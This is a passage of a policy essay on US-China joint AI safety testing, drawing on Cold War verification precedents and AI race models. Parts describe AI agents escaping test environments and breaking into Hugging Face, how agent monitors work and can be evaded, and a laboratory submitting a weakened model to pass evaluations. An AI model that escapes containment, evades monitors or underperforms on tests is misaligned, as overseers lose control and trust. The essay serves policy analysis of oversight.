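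President Reagan accepted much of the panel's reasoning in September 1985. His National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) set a policy of keeping the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from industrial development, design and production. If national security required control over federally funded research of this kind, the government was to classify the work. Researchers would then not have to guess whether an unclassified seminar might break an export rule.

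This line between research and production is hard to apply to frontier AI. The elicitation work behind a published safety test may be ordinary research, while the same work on an unreleased model is closer to product development, and the company keeps that work secret for commercial reasons. NSDD-189 would protect a joint paper on the reliability of published tests, but it offers little guidance on two governments testing a company's secret model.

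Conservatives continued to object to the exchanges. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* acknowledged some value in them but called for exhaustive risk assessments before any new scientific program. Corson's panel had suggested a simpler reform to the academies' agreement, under which each country chose whom to send. The panel wanted the hosts to invite at least half of the visitors, based on their published work. This would be a good rule for joint AI tests, because the host could ask for a known specialist in measurement and it would be harder to send an intelligence officer with a thin research record.

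### Locks that Washington could explain, and locks it couldn't

Corson's panel looked for harm from exchanges that were mostly about general science. Governments sometimes want to go further and help a rival make its most dangerous technology safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies transfers of nuclear safety and security devices, including permissive action links.

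The early links were essentially combination locks that prevented anyone without the code from arming a weapon. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. At the end of that year, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it. The idea alone was enough for Soviet engineers to build locks that fitted their own weapons.

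Later links were more complicated. Some disabled the weapon after several wrong codes, and designers placed them deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not wire around them. To explain why such a lock is hard to bypass, an engineer has to discuss how the weapon fires. A country receiving foreign locks must either describe its warheads to the supplier or install a device it cannot fully check. Pakistani officials, for instance, feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons.

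Ding argues that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether rivals can share it. They can share a simple one by explaining the idea. A complex one includes know-how that is hard to write down, so specialists on both sides need close, repeated contact and enough trust to allow it.

American policy in the 1990s fits this argument. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories, and in 1994 their governments agreed to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. But the United States refused to share advanced warhead locks with China. Contact between American and Chinese weapons laboratories collapsed at the end of the decade, amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

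This difference is partly political, because Russia was seeking Western help at the time and relations with China were worse. The early links are better evidence for Ding's argument, because Washington described them within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, when it had very little trust in Moscow.

### A safety check and a monitor

Several AI safety measures resemble the early locks because two governments could describe them in a page or two. Examples are a common incident form, a rule that two people must approve an agent's internet access, and a way of keeping logs that the agent can't alter. Others are more like the later locks. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests without making it useless takes long practice, as does reading its internal calculations for signs of deception. Mathematical proofs that an AI system won't fail under stated conditions are hard even to discuss. The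 Republic of Agora (2025), which reposts a collection of essays on AI and nuclear weapons, blames missing technical details and poor terminology for holding back such discussions.

The break-ins of 2026 suggest a useful pair to compare: a connection check, which is simple, and an agent monitor, which is complex.

A connection check runs before a cyber test begins. A small program inside the test environment tries to reach a server that the testers control on the open internet. If the server answers, the test can't start. The program keeps trying while the agents work, and stops the test if it gets through. An American tester could explain this to a Chinese colleague in an email without revealing anything about the model, the test questions or the elicitation, and the colleague could build a version within a day.

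The check would probably have caught the configuration mistake behind Anthropic's four incidents. It would have been less effective against the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because it can find only the routes it tests.

An agent monitor might have caught those agents. It is a second AI system that reads what an agent does and alerts staff if the agent seems to be escaping. A monitor is as easy to explain as the connection check but much harder to make useful. Suppose that testers run 100,000 attempts and agents try to escape in ten of them. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless attempts will send staff about 1,000 false alerts along with the nine real ones. If its developers can cut the false alert rate to 0.1 percent without missing more escapes, staff will have about 100 false alerts to read, which is manageable.

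Making that improvement takes most of the know-how. The developers need records of real escape attempts, which may contain working methods of attack. They must also learn which harmless actions look suspicious and how agents hide harmful ones. Anyone who learns what the monitor misses can use that knowledge to get past it. Staff also need practice responding to alerts, since OpenAI's on-call team received an early one and still let the test continue.

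If the United States tried to help China build such a monitor, the work would soon become the kind of active relationship that Bucy's task force described. Chinese developers would try the American design on their own model, get too many false alerts and ask why. To answer, the Americans would need to see records of how the Chinese model behaved. Each side would learn much about the other's agents, including their weaknesses. The two governments could share the connection check now, but they would need much more contact and trust before they shared a good monitor.

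Simple techniques can also be dangerous to share. Telling a model to "think step by step" is even simpler than the connection check, and it made many models more capable. Testers should ask both whether they can explain a technique without revealing secrets and whether it would make the rival's AI more powerful. A permissive action link passes both tests, since it can be explained safely and does not make a bomb more powerful.

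A good monitor could encourage a rival to put more agents to work, just as a lock can make a government more comfortable keeping weapons ready for use. This would be a strong objection if fear of accidents were holding the rival back. But American laboratories ran their agents in 2026 without reliable monitors, and there is little reason to think that Chinese laboratories are waiting for reliable monitors before running theirs.

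## Ways to test together while revealing less

A connection check reveals nothing about either side's model, but a model test is meant to reveal something, so the model's owner needs a way to share one fact with a rival and withhold the rest. American and Soviet weapons scientists faced the same problem in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

### Measuring each other's explosions

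The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the treaty, although the US Senate had not approved it. From 1981, the American government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The evidence was poor because American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that hot rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. The analysts corrected for only about half of the difference.

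The Reagan administration wanted to measure a bomb's power on site, with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. Technicians work out the bomb's power from that speed and the properties of the rock. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement and would consider on-site measurement only if it did not reveal how a bomb was built.

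The governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14. Each side would try both methods at both sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that 45 Soviet specialists worked in Nevada and lived in a government settlement at the test site, and that the Americans flew their equipment to Semipalatinsk and drilled the hole with their own rig. In June, the governments also exchanged data on five past explosions each, including their sizes.

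A 105-page agreement set out the rules. In Nevada, Americans could not enter the fenced Soviet trailer camp without an invitation. Another fence, with signs warning of deadly force, protected the cables between the Soviet instruments and the bomb. The United States carried out six other tests during the visit, and the Soviet specialists had to stay in the settlement each time. Each side could also search the other's belongings. At Semipalatinsk, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. US officials blamed a misunderstanding, but the State Department said the three would not go back.

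The Nevada results embarrassed the US government. CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic method gave 140, the planned yield. The two methods agreed much better at Semipalatinsk. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site figure. On the day of the Semipalatinsk test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

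A country that hides the layout of the bomb's container protects its design but makes CORRTEX's yield estimate less reliable. For an explosion near 150 kilotons, a one-meter mistake about the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The materials packed around the bomb can add an error of 20 to 30 percent.

The Senate finally approved the treaty in September 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making this possible and with starting cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Van der Vink and Paine are more skeptical, arguing that seismic stations could have done about as well once scientists had calibrated them. They also quote a former Pentagon official who said some colleagues liked CORRTEX because discussing it delayed a complete test ban. Paine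 worked for an environmental group that had promoted seismic monitoring, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reached much the same technical conclusion in 1988.

### A yes or no about a warhead

The visitors in 1988 left with a number, but inspectors confirming that a closed container holds plutonium from a warhead would learn too much that way, because detailed radiation readings can reveal secrets about the weapon. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They chose an information barrier, a device or procedure that shows inspectors the result the parties agreed to share and hides the underlying data.

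*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. Detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the container. A simple computer then checks whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed threshold. Inspectors see only a yes or no. The computer has no hard drive, and nobody can rewrite its software. If anyone tries to break in, a "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the readings.

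The host needs to trust that the device won't secretly store or transmit the readings, while the inspectors need to trust that it won't show "yes" regardless of what is in the container. Each side therefore has reason to distrust a device supplied by the other. For this reason, the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* requires both sides to approve the equipment as unable to collect sensitive information or do anything beyond its agreed task.

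The Trilateral Initiative's device had an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the readings, and a secure mode that gave only a yes-or-no answer. The detectors and analysis computers worked the same way in both modes, so a correct reading of a known sample was some evidence that the device would also work on a secret one. In 2000, American scientists used a prototype in secure mode to measure a real weapon component in front of Russian visitors, and then a known sample that the Russians had picked.

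The barrier also hid faults from its developers. Both American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, and the developers spent a long time looking for the causes because they had no diagnostic information. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), from VCDNP, a disarmament center in Vienna, lists trust in the instruments among the issues the project left unresolved. The United States and Russia declared the project a success in 2002 but never negotiated the agreements needed to put it into practice.

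Britain began building a simpler barrier in 2007 with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. Their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes a battery-powered device that uses ordinary electronic parts and checks only the plutonium ratio. The two countries tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and then improved its accuracy.

An inspection exercise in 2010, in which Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons establishment, went less well. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made, and fire and explosives rules cut into the inspectors' time. The inspectors left unsure what part the building played in dismantling warheads, and could not rule out that the hosts might fool the detector. Even a perfect information barrier would have been of limited use to them, because they did not know enough about what they would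 be measuring.

### Exchanging methods without a bargain

The simplest way to protect a secret model is to keep it out of the talks and discuss only testing methods. Brookings argued for this approach in July 2026, borrowing the term "parallel" for it from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would test models and adopt precautions for its own reasons, then tell the other what it had learned. The precedent is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but each already favored the policy.

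The talks would start with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out Chinese access to American models. Brookings also wants each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. It says that at the 2024 Geneva talks, American specialists faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted toward politics and trade.

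Some experts want the governments to accept mutual limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favors safety agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft, which would stop short of arms control.

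A major advantage of parallel exchange is that it needs no inspections, because governments make no promises that others would have to verify. But explaining a test does not oblige anyone to act on the result. If a Chinese laboratory used an American method to learn that its new model could attack water utilities, and released the model anyway, the exchange would have done little for American utilities. The history of CORRTEX is another reason for McGuire's side to be impatient, since officials can use technical talks to delay limits they dislike.

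Still, McGuire's agreements would need ways of measuring AI capabilities that both governments accept, and none exist yet. Parallel exchange is therefore the better place to start, provided the experts use it to develop measurements that a later agreement could rely on.

The two countries could also discuss some subjects at little risk. Bucknall and colleagues rank shared protocols among the safer areas for cooperation and suggest common standards for protecting model weights. Each country would keep its security measures secret, but the two could agree on how an outsider might check that adequate measures exist. The researchers also cite earlier work that proposes sharing lessons from each country's AI regulation.

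### Calibrating parallel tests

When two teams run parallel tests on different secret models, they can't tell whether a gap in the scores comes from the models or from how well each team drew out its model's abilities. The Americans had a similar problem in the 1980s when they compared nuclear explosions in different rock. Data on past explosions helped because their sizes were known.

Two countries can compare their testing methods on a model that anyone can download. Suppose an American team and a Chinese team give the same public model the same 100 hacking tasks, and the American team gets 40 successes while the Chinese team gets 25. The gap must come from the teams' methods or from chance. If the Chinese team later reports 25 successes for a secret model, the Americans will know that better methods might raise the figure. They won't know by how much, because a method that helps one model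 may do less for another.

More tests can reduce random error. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for combining independent measurements of an explosion:

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

K is the uncertainty factor of each method, Z is the number of methods and F is the uncertainty factor of the combined estimate. If a single method has an uncertainty factor of 2, its estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion will mostly fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three such methods lowers the factor to about 1.5, which narrows the range to between 100 and 225 kilotons. Several independent sets of hacking tasks would narrow the estimate of an AI model's ability in a similar way, but they would not correct a mistake they all shared, such as stopping every attempt too early.

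The two sides can also limit what they report. They might say only whether a model solved more than 10 percent of the tasks, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the detail in aerial photographs. They should fix the threshold in advance and use it only once. A rival that could keep choosing new thresholds could halve the range of possible scores with each answer, and seven answers would reveal the exact score on a 100-task test.

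Under this arrangement, a government could still lie about a secret model. Its rival needs some assurance about the test itself to check the answer.

### Secure enclaves

Outside testing of a secret model usually forces one side to expose something. Either the testers hand over their questions, which the developer could then study in advance, or the developer hands over the model's weights (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the testers' secrets especially badly. These arrangements are also slow. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), outside audits typically need long legal agreements, a secure room or tight limits on the questions.

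A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should not be able to read. A test in one would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides write the testing program together, and both inspect it.
2. The operator loads the program into the enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in.
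3. Each side checks the signature and fingerprint. If they are correct, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the testers send in the encrypted questions.
4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave and runs the test.
5. The program releases the agreed result and erases everything else.

The enclave thus acts as an information barrier that protects secrets on both sides. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the nonprofit OpenMined describes a small trial of this approach that it ran in 2024 with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, using Nvidia H100 chips. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and some questions from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. It produced useful feedback on security and ease of use, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial missed its main goal because neither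 side had a real secret to protect.

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outside testers evaluated a proprietary model in an enclave without seeing the weights or showing Google their questions. This is real progress, but the enclave ran on Google's cloud. An evaluator who does business with Google may accept that, but a Chinese ministry probably would not. An American laboratory would be just as reluctant to load its weights onto a machine in Beijing, where engineers could attack the chip directly.

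The rivals might buy a batch of identical machines, let one side choose at random which to use, and let the other take the rest apart. This would help against tampering with individual machines, but not against a flaw the manufacturer put in all of them. They could also place the machines in a third country and jointly guard them.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes another trial, a search for sensitive biological material in a training dataset that the research group EleutherAI kept private. The evaluator tried a keyword method, using ordinary subjects such as influenza in place of dangerous ones. In March 2026, NIST announced that it would use OpenMined's software in its own research on AI evaluation.

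A more ambitious design would let auditors examine the calculations inside a model and alter them to see how its behavior changes. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, developed it with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services (2026). The auditors could learn far more than a score, such as whether the model was hiding an ability. But these calculations contain much more information than a yes or no, so the enclave would need very good controls on what leaves it.

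Faults are hard to diagnose in an enclave, as they were in the Trilateral device. In the allied institutes' 2024 pilot, the teams read the transcripts together and found out why their mathematics scores differed, but an enclave would prevent them from doing this. Testers could copy the device's open and secure modes by first running a public model with everything visible, fixing the program, and only then loading the secret model.

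### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the testers publish a fingerprint of their questions. The developer then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm a statement without learning the data behind it. The proof would show that a model matching the first fingerprint got the reported score on questions matching the second. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers have already studied such proofs as a way to protect weights while a model runs.

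The basic version of such a proof hides the weights from the testers, but the developer still sees the questions because it needs them to run the model. Hiding both takes further cryptography. Producing a proof also takes far more computing than running the model, which makes hacking tests difficult because an agent may process millions of tokens in one attempt. For now, proofs look more practical for short tests, or for spot checks on a few steps of a long one.

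Neither a proof nor an enclave can establish that a laboratory submitted its best model. The laboratory could submit a weaker one, or train a copy to refuse anything that looks like hacking. Fingerprints help somewhat, because inspectors could check whether a model later put into service matches the one they tested. They would need access to the working system for this. The laboratory might also have a stronger model that it never mentioned.

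### An example: help with cyberattacks

Suppose the United States and China want to know whether their unreleased models could help criminals break into water utilities. Each country writes 30 tasks set in an invented utility with invented software, so that neither exposes a real one. The question they agree on is whether a model can complete any of the 60 attacks. The options compare as follows:

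| Option | What a rival learns | What it proves | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods | How the host would design and score the test | That the host has a workable method | Whether the host ever runs it |
| Both test one public model | The shared tasks and the host's skill at elicitation | How the two teams' scores compare | What the secret models can do |
| Each tests its own secret model and reports yes or no | The shared tasks and the host's answer | Very little without trust | Whether the answer is true |
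| Test in an enclave | The answer and the testing program | That the model in the enclave gave this result, if the machine is sound | Whether it was the best model, with good elicitation |
| Cryptographic proof | The answer and the model's fingerprint | That the model with this fingerprint gave this result | Whether it was the best model, with good elicitation |
| Teams work side by side on a secret model | Transcripts, elicitation methods and staff skills | Most about what the model can do | Whether the host has a better model |

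An enclave is harder to use here than in a test of written questions. The agent needs a simulated network to attack, so the whole invented utility has to run inside the enclave. The simulation must have no route to the internet, which the connection check would verify.

Even an honest "no" doesn't prove that a model can't carry out the attacks. If a model had a 5 percent chance of completing each attack, it would still fail all 60 about one time in twenty (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). So a "no" makes a success rate much above 5 percent unlikely, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. Criminals who used a model with a 5 percent success rate against 200 similar utilities could expect to break into about ten.

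The United States and China could start with the first two options soon, using an ordinary public model and older elicitation methods. An enclave would be worth the trouble mainly if something depended on the result, such as an agreement not to release models that pass a certain threshold. Both governments would also have to be ready for the test to confirm a dangerous capability. An enclave can hide how an American model breaks into a water utility, but China would still learn that the model can do it.

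## Whether knowing a rival's AI capabilities calms or speeds up a race

Chinese officials who learn that an American model can break into a water utility learn how advanced American AI is, as well as that the danger exists. They may relax if they had feared the Americans were further ahead, but if they find that they are only slightly behind, they may rush to catch up and skip safety work. Game theorists have modeled which reaction to expect, and they reach different answers mostly because they make different assumptions about what a rival can do with the information.

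### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

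A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, sets how much skill matters. When μ is large, teams tend to be far apart in skill, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

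For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the Nash equilibrium is the point where neither team can do better by changing its own safety level.

Suppose first that nobody knows any capability, not even their own. Both teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, and each extra win is worth s, so it gains sε. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, its chance of success falls by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2.

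Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses safety s = x/2. If the rival follows this rule, its score is half its capability, so a team with capability x wins with probability 2(x − s). Its expected payoff is 2s(x − s), which is highest at s = x/2. The more capable team therefore always wins. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3.

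If both capabilities are public, everything depends on the leader's lead, Δ. The weaker team can overtake only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or 1 if its lead is greater than e. With e = 1 and μ = 1, its safety level equals its lead. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so the risk is again 2/3.

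The same formulas give these risks of disaster for other values:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| e = 1/2, μ = 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

Most of the increase in danger in the table comes when teams learn their own capabilities, and AI laboratories already test their own models. Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own is therefore too strong for joint testing. The relevant comparison is between the last two columns, which show the effect of opening up to a rival. Doing so makes no difference in one case, raises the danger by about eight percentage points in another, and lowers it by about fourteen when the rivals dislike each other less. Their paper also notes that public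 knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and e are low.

Public knowledge leads to worse outcomes in the middle row because a leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, however capable both are. When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners much, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which is less common than a close race.

The number of competitors also affects the risk, which is relevant because the United States and China each have several laboratories. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk under public knowledge rises from 2/3 with two teams to 5/6 with five.

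This model's results depend mostly on three assumptions: any lead guarantees victory, the teams choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other afterwards, and each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Information can therefore change only what a team believes about the ranking. A joint test might also convince both governments that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, but the model excludes this possibility. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does include the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and looks for the level of harm at which pausing becomes a state's best choice. In a model like that, evidence of danger could lead a racing government to pause.

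### When the leader can still lose

Research involves luck, and the better team doesn't always get there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the Oxford model for two states but replace certain victory with odds. If one state's score is ahead of the other's by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

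The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time at m = 1 and about 95 percent at m = 6. At m = 6, even a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the model becomes the same as the earlier one.

Public information now has two opposite effects. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety sharply to get ahead when they learn that they are close. The second effect is strong only if a small performance advantage is likely to decide the race. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and riskier above it.

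Even then, openness need not add much risk. When the leader is certain to win, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49.5 percent for the same values, whether knowledge of capabilities is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was possible and could forecast how long it would take to build. The Americans had also started hiding their results by then. They later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

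Nobody has measured m for AI. If laboratories keep overtaking each other and a few months' lead brings no lasting power, m is low and governments have little to fear from openness. A government will think m is very high if it expects the first laboratory that automates its own research to stay ahead permanently. What officials believe about m may matter more than its true value, because officials choose how much safety to give up before anyone knows that value.

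The researchers also consider a version in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. This raises the risk whatever the states know about each other, because each state's precautions slow only that state, which gets only part of the benefit. This version is more realistic for AI, since a laboratory in second place can also have a serious accident.

### Seeing whether the rival slows down

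In both of these models, rivals learn each other's strength but can't respond to each other's behavior. Information looks much more useful when they can. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose technology becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, so once the risk is high enough, each would like to stop, provided the other stops too.

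If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and stop too. If firms find out only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. With a long enough delay, both may race until disaster strikes.

Better monitoring can also backfire when firms have only moderate trust in each other, meaning that each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so a firm that would have stopped right away may instead wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early works again only when detection becomes even faster.

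Their later paper fits unreleased models better. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two rivals would do this without a government forcing them. Each chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. In the simplest version there is a constant risk of disaster, λ, whenever AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. There are then three cases:

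- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace together, because racing pays better.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, holding back together is stable and racing at full speed for ever is not.

With g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

Suppose each firm's new models become visible to its rival only after a delay L. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. If restrained firms work at half speed (g = 1/2) and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed development. In the middle case, restraint lasts only if L is below a certain limit. Below the lower boundary, restraint fails even if the delay is short, and above the upper boundary it lasts whatever the delay.

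The models concern firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If the two governments want to hold back, these models are a better guide to joint testing than the Oxford model, because tests could then show whether the other side is advancing only as fast as safety allows or racing. In 2026 neither government has promised to slow down, which limits the value of testing. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains, a developer can learn from an evaluation that its AI has become more capable than it can safely handle, but it must still be able to hold back.

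Everyone in these models also knows how large λ is, but real governments don't. A government that thinks the risk is tiny will race however transparent its rival is. Tests that give both sides the same evidence about the danger could therefore do more good than tests that reveal who is ahead.

### A warning is also news of progress

Evidence of an AI model's dangers is hard to share without revealing its developer's progress. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The disclosure alerted defenders that they needed to patch their software, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could now build. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

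*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can publish proof of it. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. The proof makes speeding up look riskier. But advanced laboratories are more likely to make such findings, so the proof also suggests that the first laboratory is ahead and that there is something worth pursuing.

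In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and a rival benefits from speeding up if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. If every laboratory had to publish its findings, the rival would therefore always speed up. When publication is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose if the rival speeds up. With a moderate reward for reporting, about 18 percent of advanced laboratories with a finding publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival takes this into account and speeds up after about 61 percent of published findings.

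Warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident in that example. Larger rewards bring more warnings but also more racing, and beyond a certain point they do more harm than good.

In the example, adding a confidential route to defenders cuts the chance that a public warning provokes the rival from 61 percent to 8 percent, even if that route reaches fewer defenders than a public warning does. It also makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

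This result does not carry over directly to the US-China incident channel. Ding assumes that the competitor can't see the confidential reports, but on this channel the competitor's government receives them. A Chinese ministry that hears about a new hacking ability can tell Chinese utilities what to patch and also tell Chinese laboratories what is now possible. A sender could reduce this problem by describing the flaw and the fix but not how well the model performed.

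Some evidence suggests that laboratories respond to news about rivals' capabilities. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Public records don't show whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

### The missile gap

The Cold War offers a test of these ideas. In October 1957, the month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, its leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would think itself hopelessly behind and give way. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but instead of giving way, Washington hurried to build its own. By 1961, according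 to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

They use the episode to show how secrecy can speed up a race. If Moscow had credibly revealed its real strength, they argue, a dangerous buildup might not have happened. This is plausible, but the case fits their model only loosely. The model covers a race to be first with a new technology, whereas by 1958 both countries could build the missiles and were competing to have more of them.

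Satellite photographs eventually corrected the American estimates. The first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Officials stopped worrying about a Soviet lead but kept building, and the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and a president who has promised more missiles can't easily cancel them after photographs show that the rival has few.

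On October 21, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric made the new assessment public in a speech. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Khrushchev already knew how small his arsenal was, but he and everyone else learned from the speech that the United States knew it too, so his bluff no longer worked.

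About seven months later, Khrushchev decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. Historians still argue about his reasons. He wrote in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but also that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. Gilpatric's speech probably contributed, because it exposed Khrushchev's bluff and left him needing a quick substitute for long-range missiles, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

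The reaction fits poorly with the idea that a state competes less once it knows it is far behind. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) fits it better. In the model, the weaker state waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, a wide gap between the rivals lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

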